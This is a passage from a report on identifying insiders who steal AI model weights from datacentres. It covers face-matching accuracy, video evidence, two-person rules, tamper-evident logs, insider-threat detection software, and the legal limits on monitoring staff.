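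A guard who compares faces with access cards does much the same job. In these conditions, about one in seven people with someone else's card would have got past. The figure at a datacentre could be higher, because the photographs in the test were only a few days old and the researchers chose lookalikes from just 17 students of each sex. A dishonest technician could borrow the card of the closest lookalike among several hundred colleagues. Burton and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which supermarket cashiers checked photographs on credit cards. The cashiers detected 66 percent of the false cards when the photograph did not particularly resemble the shopper, but only 36 percent when the researchers had chosen a lookalike.

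White and colleagues later tested 27 officers and 38 students on pairs of photographs. One picture in each pair was new and the other was either two years old or from an official identity document. The participants recognised only 71 percent of the pairs that showed the same person, and correctly rejected 89 percent of the pairs that did not. The officers took much longer than the students but were not significantly more accurate overall. An investigator who sees no match between the door footage and Koller's five-year-old staff photograph therefore has only weak evidence that she stayed out. Retaking staff photographs every year or two would be a cheap improvement.

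The officers had done the job for almost nine years on average, but the longer-serving ones were no more accurate. White and colleagues suggest this is because officers rarely find out about their mistakes. Some officers scored 100 percent and others below 70 percent on tasks where guessing would give 50. A company that wants its own staff to compare faces should therefore test several people and choose the most accurate, whatever their job titles.

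Later research supports the general result. According to *Face matching in a long task*, people typically make mistakes on 10 to 20 percent of comparisons, even with high-quality photographs taken on the same day. In its experiments, enforced rests and switching desks did not maintain accuracy over a long session. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports that people get considerably worse at noticing mismatches as a session goes on. An investigator who has spent six hours comparing stills from the door camera should not be the only person to judge the crucial still.

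### Examiners and super-recognisers

Forensic facial examiners and super-recognisers both do considerably better than the passport officers. Examiners are usually highly trained professionals who compare faces for investigations and courts, while super-recognisers have an unusual natural ability with faces. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared seven super-recognisers with examiners and students on two tests. On difficult pairs of images, the super-recognisers scored 97 percent, the examiners 90 and the students 82. On a harder test, finding a person in a list of lookalikes chosen by software, they scored 76, 69 and 46 percent. The differences between super-recognisers and examiners could be due to chance, especially with only seven super-recognisers. *Selecting police super-recognisers* also found superior ability among police super-recognisers on difficult images,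 often taken years apart.

An examiner may be more useful than a super-recogniser in a disputed case. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, asked both groups to rate pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from "different" to "same". The examiners used the whole scale and agreed with each other more, while the super-recognisers tended to give high-confidence answers. An investigator with one blurred image of Koller needs someone who is willing to say that a match is probable but not certain.

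Phillips and colleagues (2018) tested how well examiners, super-recognisers, students and four algorithms could tell whether difficult pairs of face images showed the same person. Examiners did much better than students. Combining one examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements, which suggests that people and software make somewhat different mistakes.

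### Searching the staff database

Face recognition software compares templates, as a biometric door does. It can check the footage against Koller's photograph alone. If the investigators have no suspect and the law allows it, the software can instead search the whole staff database for the most similar faces.

NIST tests both tasks and publishes new results throughout the year. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* covers one-to-one results up to 6 November 2026. When the software was set to wrongly match one pair of strangers in a million, the best algorithms failed to match about 0.15 percent of travellers at border crossings to their own visa photographs. When the second image came from a self-service kiosk, where people may not face the camera and the lighting varies, the best algorithms failed almost 4 percent of the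 time. Conditions at a datacentre's door camera are probably closer to those at the kiosk than to those at a staffed border desk.

NIST sets the match threshold so that no more than 3 in 1,000 searches for people not in the database return a false match. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* reports that, in the results of 4 September 2026, the median algorithm missed 0.61 percent of people in a database of 640,000 and 10.34 percent in one of 12 million. Even a large datacentre campus has only a few thousand staff and contractors, so the size of its database should cause few missed matches.

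The angle of the face matters much more. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reports that an algorithm by the French company Idemia missed 0.05 percent of people when both images were frontal police photographs, 0.55 percent when one came from a webcam and 7.5 percent when one showed the face in profile. Other companies' algorithms did better on profiles. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, reports that the leading algorithms' errors on faces turned by more than 45 degrees had fallen by more than two-thirds in three years, while accuracy on frontal police photographs had hardly changed. Klare works for ROC, a company that sells such software, but the figures come from NIST's results.

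Workers on building sites often wear dust masks. NIST's results on masked faces are older, and newer ones are hard to find. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report* describes tests of algorithms submitted after March 2020. Error rates on masked faces had fallen by about a quarter on average since companies began training their software for masks, but accuracy was still significantly lower than on uncovered faces. A site can avoid the problem by having people lower their masks in the entry vestibule.

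Errors also fall unevenly on different groups. In NIST's one-to-one results of September 2026, described in Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026), West Africans had the highest disparity of any regional group for 97.3 percent of the algorithms. Women had a higher disparity than men for 98.8 percent, and people aged 65 to 99 had the highest of any age group for 98.2 percent. The size of the gap varied considerably between algorithms, and the most accurate ones did not always have the smallest gaps.

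A low average error rate can hide a much larger risk for some staff. In a hypothetical example, investigators search for an unknown woman's face at a site with 40 female staff. The software's average false match rate is 1 in 10,000, but it confuses two women ten times as often. The chance that it wrongly matches at least one of the 40 is then about 3.9 percent, compared with 0.4 percent at the average rate. A company can measure this risk before it needs the software by running its own door footage against its staff photographs.

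### Who checks the candidate list

When the software lists possible matches, a person usually has to decide whether one of them is right. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* tested this with real passport photographs and commercial software. Untrained participants made mistakes on more than half of the lists. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 lists a day were no better than students. The task is hard because the software selects the faces that most resemble the one in question.

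Whether a search has a threshold also affects what its results mean. NIST (2020) uses "identification" for searches with a threshold and "investigation" for those without one. Without a threshold, the software returns the nearest faces in the database, however poor the resemblance. If the person at the door was a burglar who had never worked for the company, the search would still produce a list of employees, and the person at the top would be an innocent employee who looked quite like the burglar.

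The reviewer should therefore be free to reject everyone on the list, and should not know which candidate the software ranked first or whose card opened the door. Otherwise the review may add little to the evidence the investigators already had.

### What changes on video

Most of NIST's tests use still photographs, often of people standing still for the camera. Its video evaluation is closer to the conditions at a datacentre. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) tested 31 algorithms from 11 developers in 2024, partly on footage that NIST had also used in 2015. The table compares the best algorithm from 2015 with the best from 2024. False positives are matches returned for people who were not in the database, and NIST allowed the same number in both years.

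| Setting | Cameras and people filmed | People in the database | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service boarding gate | 1 webcam, 250 people | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | Under 0.5% |
| Airport-style concourse | 10 professional cameras, 50 people | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Sports arena | 11 consumer cameras, 50 people | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
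| Public space | Professional and older cameras, 80 people | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Television footage | TV cameras, 500 people | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

Results from 2015 are therefore a poor guide to current software. But the boarding gate was the easier setting in both years, even though it had only one webcam and its database was the same size as the concourse's. The two tests used different amounts of footage, so their error rates aren't strictly comparable. The result still supports buying a good camera for a narrow door before buying more cameras for the open hall.

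NIST counted an algorithm as successful if it matched the person at any point in the clip, even if it lost track of them several times. One good frame can therefore be enough, even if the rest are bad. It helps if people face a camera for a few seconds, as they do while scanning a fingerprint in a vestibule.

The test also covered filming at long distances with powerful lenses. Recognition was possible at 300 metres even when moving air distorted the image, but it became much less accurate at 650 metres and beyond. The loss of accuracy might matter at a perimeter fence but not inside a machine hall, because no hall is that long.

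Research on ordinary surveillance cameras is less encouraging. *GaitFace* (2026), which presents a collection of face and walking footage filmed at long range, notes that face recognition models trained on large, high-quality collections become much less accurate on low-resolution surveillance images. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026) gathered 5,004 faces from three widely used surveillance cameras, including some indoors. Low light, steep angles and movement had distorted many of them in several ways at once. The paper introduces software that scores the quality of such images, but does not measure how often people or algorithms could identify the faces. A company could use such a score to pick the best frame for an examiner, or to find out before a theft that a door camera captures faces poorly at night.

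### What carries over from airports and streets

Datacentres have some advantages over the places in NIST's tests. The company has a photograph of everyone who is supposed to be there, and it can retake bad ones. It controls the doors and lights, and the same people pass the same cameras every day. The door log may also narrow the candidates to the 30 people who were in the hall.

However, NIST's *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* describes the people in its footage as generally neither cooperative nor actively uncooperative, and it excludes the detection of deliberate evasion. A thief who works in the building knows where the cameras are and can look at the floor. The miss rates in the table may therefore be reasonable estimates for honest staff but too low for a thief.

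Similar caution applies to the human experiments. The Glasgow camera was much worse than a modern one, so strangers might do better with current footage, though people in the Bruce experiments made errors even with good images. None of the experiments described here tested colleagues at a worksite where everyone wore the same clothes.

### Shift changes, building crews and hard hats

At a shift change, people enter in groups and block the camera's view of those behind them. Suppose two people walk towards a door camera mounted 2.6 metres above the floor, one 80 centimetres behind the other. The person in front is 1.75 metres tall and 3.7 metres from the camera, and the face of the person behind is 1.6 metres above the floor. The line from the camera to that face clears the front person's head by only about 3 centimetres, so a hard hat on the front person would block the view of the face behind.

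A higher camera would see over the hard hat but look down more steeply on people wearing one. If the brim sticks out 6 centimetres and the eyes are 4 centimetres below it, the brim hides the eyes from any camera that looks down at more than about 34 degrees. A camera looking down at 15 degrees can see under the brim, unless the wearer bows their head by 20 degrees to watch their step or read a phone. The hard hat also covers the hair, which people who don't know the wearer may rely on when they compare faces.

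An entry vestibule solves most of this by admitting people one at a time, so each person stands alone in front of the camera and a guard can ask them to lift their head or remove a helmet. Where a vestibule would be too slow, a second camera on the other side of the door gives another chance to record a face that someone blocked from the first camera's view.

Another reason building crews are harder to identify than permanent staff is that they may work at the site for only a few weeks, so the guards and technicians never get to know them well enough to recognise them in poor footage. An electrician's foreman and crewmates can, but they may be working in another city by the time anyone discovers a theft, so investigators should find out quickly who they are. The site should also photograph each worker on their first day rather than rely on a picture from the subcontractor.

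Large numbers on helmets and vests also help identify workers in aisles where their faces are too small to recognise. At 250 pixels per metre, a 10-centimetre digit is about 25 pixels tall, which should be easy to read. But a number identifies only the vest, just as a badge record identifies only the card. Workers can swap vests, so investigators need footage from the door that shows the number and the worker's face together.

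### Following one person from camera to camera

Suppose the route from the door to the rack has ten changes of camera, and an investigator has a 98 percent chance of picking out the right person after each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of following the same person all the way is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. At 95 percent per change, it is only 60 percent. Most mistakes will probably happen at a few difficult points, such as a blind corner where several technicians pass at once, so adding a camera there may help more than improving all the other cameras.

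Software can also match sightings of the same person across cameras, which is called re-identification. It usually relies on overall appearance, especially clothing, so it works less well if everyone wears the same company jacket. NIST's video evaluation excludes re-identification, and independent results for uniformed crews in machine halls are hard to find. A company that buys such software should test it at a shift change on employees whose routes it already knows.

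Investigators can check their work by also following the person to the exit. If the route begins with Koller's face at the entrance and ends with Jonas Weber's face on the way out, they have confused the two along the way. If it begins and ends with Koller's face, they can be more confident, although two mistakes could have cancelled out.

Investigators can also identify a person by tracking everyone else in the footage. If 12 people were in the hall when someone opened the rack, and the footage shows 11 of them elsewhere in the hall at that moment, the twelfth is the likely suspect even if the camera at the rack never showed their face. This takes a lot of work, and it fails if someone entered without appearing on camera.

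### Gait and clothing

Gait, the way a person walks, can help identify them when the face is too small or turned away. *GaitFace* treats it as a useful complement to face recognition because it remains informative at distances where facial detail is lost. But the paper also notes that researchers typically test gait recognition at short to medium range, and that few public datasets combine faces and gait at long range. NIST's video evaluation does not cover gait.

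Inside a datacentre, gait is a weaker cue than the face. In the Glasgow experiment, students who knew the lecturers could make little use of walk, body shape and clothing when the researchers hid the lecturers' heads. Burton and colleagues found this surprising, since most people assume they can recognise a friend by their walk, and called for more research. Software may detect differences that people miss, but it needs an earlier recording of each person walking. A technician pushing a trolley of servers or wearing new safety boots may also walk differently than in that recording.

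Clothing is most useful for following someone within a single shift. If the door camera shows Koller in a jacket with a strip of tape on the left sleeve, investigators can look for the same tape in aisle footage from ten minutes later. Clothing is much less useful for naming someone on another day, because people change or lend their clothes. In Koller's case, the camera above the aisle showed only a dark jacket. If 22 of the 30 people on shift were wearing the company's dark jacket, the footage would rule out the other eight, provided none of them had borrowed one.

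## Guarding against insiders who know the system

Even if investigators recognise Maria Koller in the door footage, they still have to show that she was doing something wrong, because she works in that hall. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) describes a financial analyst who came to the office every Sunday and copied the records of 20,000 mortgage applicants to a USB stick. His employer noticed the odd hours but thought he was hardworking. Over two years he took and sold more than two million records. CERT, the research group at Carnegie Mellon University that produced the guide, has collected over 3,000 insider incidents. Courts had convicted the insider or found them liable in each case, so the collection offers little evidence about insiders whom nobody caught.

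### How inside knowledge weakens evidence

A picture of a burglar in a machine hall is nearly conclusive because a burglar has no innocent reason to be there, but a technician pictured there may only be doing routine work. Records of what staff were supposed to be doing, such as shift rosters, therefore matter as much as records of where they were.

Staff also learn which controls work. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a Russian nuclear institute that had two radiation detectors on the way to its vault. The institute switched off the better one every Thursday because emissions from a neighbouring building triggered it, and everyone who worked there knew. Datacentre staff will likewise know which cameras have been broken for months, and probably how long the site keeps its footage. The company can repair faults quickly and tell few people about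 retention periods. Hidden cameras would reduce what insiders know, but the law may restrict them.

Some insiders manage the access records themselves. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia while working at the FBI, could search the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Similarly, a badge administrator may be able to see which door records an investigator has requested.

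An administrator's clean record is weak evidence of innocence if the administrator could have edited it. Evidence against other people has the same problem. If Jonas Weber ran the badge database, a log entry naming Koller would be less convincing, because Weber could have written it. Before questioning anyone, investigators should work out who could have changed each record they plan to rely on.

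### Two people at all times

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires two authorised people to be in a Red Zone at all times. It also requires dual authorisation for sensitive computer operations, so a command runs only after two people approve it. If the operation involves weights, at least one of them must be a custodian, a person with the standard's highest level of vetting. A company can enforce dual authorisation by splitting a decryption key so that neither person can use it alone.

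Other versions of the two-person rule are less strict. Secure Controls Framework's *Dual Authorization for Physical Access* (2026) requires two people with separate cards, keys or PINs to enter a highly sensitive area, but does not require both to stay. Even if both stay, the second person can notice a theft only if they understand what the first is doing. A guard paired with a storage engineer can see the engineer typing but probably can't tell a routine check from copying a checkpoint.

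Custodians fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. The company interviews them and their referees, and screens them again every 13 months. Vetting can miss people who change later. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant where, as Bunn and Sagan note, he had been a trusted employee for many years.

Suppose a laboratory has 20 custodians, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of turning thief in a given year. If they turn independently of one another, the chance that at least one does is:

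1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095

Twenty people form 190 possible pairs. The chance that both members of a particular pair turn is 0.005², or 1 in 40,000, so the chance that some pair turns is about:

190 × 0.005² ≈ 0.005

The two-person rule therefore seems to cut the risk from 9.5 percent to about 0.5 percent. The actual risk should be even lower, because two people who turned separately would also have to find out about each other and get on the same shift.

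### Why pairs are riskier than the arithmetic suggests

The calculation depends on custodians turning independently, and there are several reasons why they might not.

One custodian can recruit another. If every custodian who turns dishonest approaches a friend among the other custodians, and the friend agrees one time in five, the chance of a dishonest pair rises to about 2.3 percent, five times what it would be if custodians turned dishonest independently. Friends are also more likely to trust each other with such a proposal, and they may ask to work the same shifts.

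A shared grievance has a similar effect. Suppose nobody turns in a normal year, but in one year out of ten the company announces layoffs and each custodian's chance of turning rises to 5 percent. Each custodian's average chance is still 0.5 percent a year, but the chance that at least two of the 20 turn is 26 percent in a layoff year, or 2.6 percent a year overall.

Thieves can coerce two honest insiders at once. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves held both managers' families and forced the two to help. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Vetting custodians for loyalty doesn't prevent this kind of theft, because even loyal people may comply to protect their families.

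Conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. That share would be hard to explain if people became disloyal independently, since they would seldom end up in the same crime. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered human intelligence operations highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability. Those experts were assessing the theft of research ideas, but a recruiter could approach a custodian in much the same way.

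Rotation makes it harder for two dishonest custodians to get on the same shift. If a computer picks two of the 20 custodians at random for each of 730 shifts a year, any given pair will be on duty together about four times. Those shifts are enough for a theft, but they are rare and hard to predict. Rotation fails if custodians can swap shifts freely. A record of swaps would help investigators.

Rotation does nothing against a gang that takes hostages after seeing the roster. A better defence is to require a third approval from someone at another site and to delay large transfers of weights by several hours. The gang would then have to control more people for longer, and someone might raise the alarm in the meantime.

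### Separating the people who run the records

Separation of duties means dividing a task or system so that one person cannot misuse it without help. For attribution, the most important division is between people who can access the weights and those who control the access records.

| Job | What this person runs | What somebody else should control |
|---|---|---|
| Storage administrator | The arrays that hold weights and backups | The log of who read each file |
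| Badge administrator | Cards and door permissions | The archive of door events |
| Video technician | Cameras and their settings | Stored footage and its deletion dates |
| Guard | Doors and live camera views | The badge database and recordings |

Guards committed 41 percent of the thefts in a database of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Hiring more guards therefore adds potential thieves as well as potential witnesses, and Bunn and Sagan advise managers not to assume that it improves security.

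Backups are easy to overlook. Gardner and colleagues recommend that one person make them, a second restore them, and a third carry the tapes off site. They also warn that staff can easily get around a separation that exists only as a written policy. If the badge administrator's password also opens the video archive, the duties in the table above are separated in name only.

A small company may not have enough people to fill these roles. It may also hire one contractor to run both its badges and its cameras, which again gives one party control of both records. Even a large company usually has a few administrators who control the login system for everything else. They may be able to act as any of the people in the table, so their activity needs to be recorded in a log they do not control.

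### Logs that reveal tampering

A company can make it hard to alter a log without anyone noticing by using a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short number, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single character produces a completely different number. In a hash chain, the system calculates the hash of each entry from the text of that entry and the hash of the one before it:

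hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone changes the time of Koller's entry from 01:52 to 01:25, the entry no longer matches its stored hash. Correcting that hash breaks the match with the next entry, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor who recalculates the chain can see where the mismatch begins.

However, anyone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, and the altered chain would look intact. The system should therefore send its latest hash at short intervals to somebody its administrators cannot influence, such as an outside auditor. If it does so every ten minutes, an administrator who rewrites last month's entries will produce a chain that conflicts with thousands of hashes the auditor already holds. The auditor does not need to see the log, only the hashes, which take up 32 bytes each and disclose practically nothing about the staff.

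The chain can show that someone altered the log, but it cannot recover the original text. To recover it, the site needs a second copy, written in real time to storage that the badge administrator cannot erase. The newest entries are still exposed until the next hash goes out.

Neither measure corrects a wrong entry, so if the database lists a card under the wrong name, the chain preserves the mistake. Sites should therefore record changes to the database in a separate chain, with the name of whoever made them. They can protect video in the same way by hashing each clip as the recorder saves it.

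### Counting drives and searching people

A media inventory lists every drive and tape by serial number, with its location and the person responsible for it. Regular counts shorten the period in which a missing item could have disappeared. If staff count spare drives once a month and work two shifts a day, someone could have taken a missing drive during any of about 60 shifts. A daily count reduces that to two. The length of this period also mattered when two hard drives went missing from the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in 2000. Storage arrays can usually report the serial numbers of their installed drives automatically, so staff mainly need to count the items on the shelves.

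Someone other than the storekeeper should count the inventory and compare the result with purchase and destruction records. Otherwise, someone could have taken home a drive that is listed as destroyed. The count won't reveal whether someone copied a drive and put it back, because it covers only the objects and not the information on them.

Numbered seals are supposed to show whether anyone has opened a storage case, but people usually trust them too much. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of seal in common use, which found that people could defeat every type without the usual inspections detecting it. An intact seal is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has touched the drive inside.

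Exit searches are meant to catch anyone carrying out a drive of stolen weights. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on one drive, so random searches are less useful than they would be against someone who steals a little at a time. If guards search one person in ten, a thief who needs only one trip has a 10 percent chance of being searched, while one who has to make 20 trips has an 88 percent chance of being searched at least once. A site with frontier weights therefore has good reason to screen everyone who leaves the hall, including the guards.

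Screening machines also miss things. The makers of one radiation monitor gave a security expert a test sample they were confident their machine would detect, and he carried it through undetected three times out of five. Technicians' tools also set off metal detectors, which is a reason to keep tools inside the hall permanently.

### When people leave or change jobs

Dismissal and resignation are the most common sources of stress in CERT's collection, with 375 and 245 incidents, so companies need to withdraw access promptly when people leave. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *PE-2 Physical Access Authorizations* (2025) allows 24 hours for buildings that hold confidential data and five business days for other buildings with information resources. Its companion rule, *PE-3 Physical Access Control* (2025), requires new locks if someone leaves without returning certain keys.

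Even 24 hours is a long time for a departing employee to keep access to a hall that contains model weights. A laboratory can cancel their card, accounts and PIN during their final meeting with their manager. Contractors' access is harder to cancel promptly, because a cleaning firm, for example, may not tell the datacentre that someone has left. An expiry date on every contractor's card limits how long it works after they leave.

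According to Gardner and colleagues, when people change jobs within an organisation, it often grants the access their new role requires without removing their old access. A former storage engineer who now manages the badge system may therefore have both sets of permissions, which defeats the separation of duties.

When someone with access to model weights gives notice, the company should review their recent door and storage records and save any relevant footage, because cancelling their card can't undo any theft they committed before resigning.

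### Whether software can spot an insider

Behavioural monitoring software learns what is normal for each person and flags departures from it, such as an engineer starting to come in at night or reading far more files than usual. Gardner and colleagues point out that the baseline can include a theft already under way. Software installed a year after the mortgage analyst began his Sunday visits might have learned that they were normal for him. Comparing people with colleagues in the same job helps, but it is less useful for someone with few comparable colleagues, such as the only engineer on the night shift.

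Much of the research uses data that CERT generated for a fictional company. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes one popular version, in which 70 of the 1,000 employees are malicious. A real employer would probably have far fewer. The table compares the results of using the same software in the simulated company and at a hypothetical datacentre with a single thief, assuming that it flags 90 percent of thieves and 1 percent of honest staff.

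| | Simulated company | Invented datacentre |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Thieves | 70 | 1 |
| Thieves flagged, on average | 63 | 0.9 |
| Honest staff flagged | 9 | 20 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a thief | 87% | 4% |

The software works equally well in both places, but at the datacentre about 22 of every 23 people it flags are innocent, because there are many more honest staff whom it could flag by mistake. The SL5 draft calls for protective action, including suspending access, when signs of risk emerge. A company that suspended everyone the software flagged would suspend about 22 honest people for each thief it might catch.

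Published results show the same problem. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) cut false alarms on the CERT data from about 80 a day to 6.3 by requiring several kinds of evidence before raising an alarm. That is still about 2,300 false alarms a year. Another method in the same comparison produced 0.42 a day but detected almost no insiders. The paper describes the CERT data as coming from a real company, although they are synthetic.

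Language models can still raise many false alarms when insider threats are rare. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 examined 381 ordinary logs and four that showed an insider threat. Both models found all four, but one had a false alarm rate slightly above 10 percent, which would mean around 40 false alarms. The paper also explains that accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a program that declared every log harmless would be right 99 percent of the time.

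Success on simulated insiders may not carry over to real ones. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that the CERT data have little variety of behaviour and do not represent thefts in which someone gathers data in stages. Trials on a real workforce are hard to find. Even when software flags the right person, investigators should treat its reasons with care and go back to the underlying door and storage records. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) found that the behaviours a system names as suspicious depend on whom it compares the person with. If the software flagged Koller because her account read a checkpoint at 02:14, the alarm adds no evidence beyond the storage log.

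Too many false alarms can also ruin a system that works. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium. They set off several alarms, but guards were slow to respond. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. Writing exceptions to silence false alarms creates another risk. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules, so a thief's activity may match one that everybody has forgotten.

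Colleagues may notice warning signs that software cannot detect. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 percent of the insiders had already worried supervisors or co-workers, and their employers had ignored the signs. The figure is of limited use for prediction because the study covered only known saboteurs, not employees who worried their colleagues but never did anything wrong. Reports from colleagues therefore have a base-rate problem too, but a manager can often resolve a report by talking to the employee, and may find a grievance that the company can fix.

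Narrow rules are probably more useful to a datacentre than a general score for suspicious behaviour. A site that already checks rack openings against repair orders can also check whether each read of a model checkpoint belongs to a scheduled job. Most mismatches will still be innocent, but a supervisor can resolve each one in minutes and fill in the missing paperwork that caused it.

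## Keeping staff monitoring lawful

A supervisor who compares Jonas Weber's rack openings with his repair orders is monitoring him at work, and many countries limit such monitoring. In the EU and the UK, the main limits come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Both versions cover any footage or door log that could be used to identify a person. The United States has no equivalent federal law, but a few states have strict rules on biometric data.

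### What to settle before recording starts

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the UK's data protection regulator. Under its *Data protection and monitoring workers*, an employer must write down why it is monitoring people, and "just in case" is not a good enough reason. "Investigating the theft of drives and model weights" is a better reason than "security", which could justify almost any camera, because the company can check whether each camera serves that purpose. A stated purpose also limits later uses. In one of the ICO's examples, an employer that collects network connection data to find out whether it has enough desks may not simply reuse the data to judge people's performance. Likewise, a manager may not simply use a hall's door log, kept for investigating theft, to see who comes in late.

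The employer then has to choose the least intrusive measure that would work. In another example, someone is stealing from a staff changing room. Filming inside would be unfair, so the employer films the door from outside, puts up signs and stops when the investigation ends. Similar reasoning supports cameras at hall doors and storage racks, but not in the canteen.

Staff consent seldom makes monitoring lawful, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. A private company would more often rely on its "legitimate interests", which means weighing its reasons for monitoring against the rights of its staff. It should do this in a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks, and consult staff or their union while the plans can still change.

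The company must also tell staff what it records and why. The GDPR requires it to tell them how long it keeps the data, or how it decides this. A European site therefore cannot keep its retention period secret from insiders, and a thief may wait until footage of a preparatory visit has been deleted. The company can still withhold which cameras are broken.

Only trained people who need the footage should be able to view it, but anyone who appears in it can usually request a copy. To answer a request, an operator might have to find a month of one technician's movements across 200 cameras and blur everyone else. The ICO therefore advises employers who are choosing a system to consider how easily it can retrieve recordings.

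### Why a year of footage is hard to justify

The GDPR requires a company to keep footage no longer than its purpose requires, but sets no maximum number of days. The ICO rules out keeping data in case a use for it turns up. This conflicts with attribution, because nobody knows which recordings an investigation will need until someone discovers a theft. A site with 2,000 entries a day that keeps door footage for a year holds recordings of about 730,000 entries, nearly all of them by honest people.

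The company's best argument is that it had a definite purpose from the start, even if no theft has happened yet. It can cite Linwei Ding's uploads, which Google took 19 months to notice. But one case of theft over a network is weak evidence for keeping a year of video, and a regulator could reasonably ask why 90 days would not be enough.

The company would have a stronger case if it based the retention period on how often it runs its own checks. If staff compare checkpoint reads with scheduled jobs once a quarter, a suspicious read could be three months old before anyone notices it, and the investigation needs time after that. Keeping footage for six months is then easy to defend. The regulator might reply that the company should check every week and keep less footage, which would also improve security. That argument is weaker for a planted device, which may go unnoticed however often staff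 check the reads.

Keeping only the door footage for the full period also helps, since it shows faces without showing how people spend their shifts. After 90 days, the company could encrypt this footage so that it can be opened only for a named incident and with two people's approval. If the company suspends deletion because it suspects a theft, it should record the reason and delete the footage when the case is over.

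### Biometric doors and the Serco order

The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data, produced by technical processing of someone's body or behaviour, that allows or confirms their unique identification. Ordinary footage of Maria Koller is personal data, but running face recognition on it produces biometric data. Article 9 prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless one of its exceptions applies, and the company also needs an ordinary legal basis.

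In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using face and fingerprint scanners to record when staff started and finished work. According to the ICO's *Enforcement Notice* (2024), the system covered 2,283 people at 38 sites and had made about 7 million scans. Serco argued that only biometrics could stop people clocking in for each other. Staff at one site had shared their cards and left them in communal areas, a problem that would be familiar to a datacentre operator.

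The ICO rejected this because Serco had no figures on how common the abuse was and had not shown why cards, sign-in sheets and discipline for the few offenders would not work. Staff had no clear way to refuse. When one complained, Serco offered a meeting with the supplier and told them they would have to use the system on their return. The ICO (2024) gave Serco three months to stop using the system and to destroy any biometric data it was not legally obliged to keep. In National Technology News' *ICO orders leisure firm to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff*, a Serco spokesperson replied that staff had received the system well and that outside lawyers had considered it lawful.

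Protecting model weights is a better reason to use biometrics than keeping payroll accurate. If staff share a card at a leisure centre, the employer may lose a few hours' wages, but at a datacentre, investigators may blame the wrong person for stealing model weights. The company would still need evidence to justify biometrics, such as its own records of card sharing. It should also limit fingerprint readers to the halls that need them and use ordinary cards at the front door.

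The ICO's *Can we use biometric data for time and access control and monitoring?* says employers should offer people who refuse biometric checks an alternative, such as a card or PIN, without disadvantaging anyone who chooses it. The ICO considers it "very hard to justify" a biometric door without one. But an insider who planned to lend out a card would choose the alternative. A guard could compare the faces of those who opt out with their staff photographs, though the passport officers' mistakes suggest that some people using borrowed cards would still get in.

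The company could instead rely on the exception for preventing or detecting unlawful acts, which does not require consent. The ICO accepts this exception for a bank's CCTV. Compulsory fingerprinting is more intrusive, so the same reasoning may not apply.

### Illinois and the cost of a scan

Illinois enforces its biometric privacy rules largely through private lawsuits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires companies to get written permission before scanning an employee's fingerprint or face. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that each scan without permission was a separate violation. According to Recording Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Laws*, this exposed the restaurant chain White Castle, whose staff scanned their fingerprints several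 times a shift, to as much as $17 billion in damages.

Suppose 500 staff at an Illinois datacentre each pass four fingerprint doors a day on 220 days a year, and nobody has signed a release. That makes 440,000 scans, or $440 million at $1,000 each. In August 2024, *Public Act 103-0769* limited each person to at most one recovery for repeated scans of the same feature by the same method, which reduces the total here to $500,000. The amendment also accepts electronic signatures, so the company can obtain the release on a screen when it enrols someone.

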